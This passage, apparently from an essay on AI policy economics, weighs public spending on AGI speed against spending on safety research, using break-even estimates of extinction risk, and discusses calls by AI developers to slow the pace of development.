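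Suppose the risk is 5% and safety work now cuts it by half a percentage point a year. Spending the money on safety would do as much good as getting AGI four days sooner if it made a single year's safety work 2% more productive. If the money could instead bring AGI 22 days sooner, as estimated earlier, the safety work would have to become 9% more productive. Both gains seem achievable in a field with more promising ideas than people to test them, though the money would achieve little if it only raised researchers' salaries.

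### Buying speed while developers ask for time

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that AI had started to improve itself across the industry, and argued for slowing development to give people an extra year or two to prepare. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace between companies, and seeking cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

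President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News.

Developers have commercial reasons to want a slowdown that also binds their rivals, so their request for one doesn't prove that the danger is high. By the worked example, if AGI would end all deaths, a two-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1.5 percentage points. If AGI would do less for people's health, a smaller reduction would be enough.

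If developers agree to slow down, their agreement will set the pace, and extra public money may not bring AGI any sooner. If it doesn't, *d* in the break-even formula would be zero, and the sciences that gave up their grants would get nothing in return. Even a one-year delay would be more than 16 times as long as the 22 days that the NSF's whole budget might save.

If nobody slows down, the money could still bring AGI a few days sooner. But companies and countries racing one another would be less likely to stop and study a finished AGI before releasing it, and Bostrom's case for reaching AGI quickly depends on that pause.
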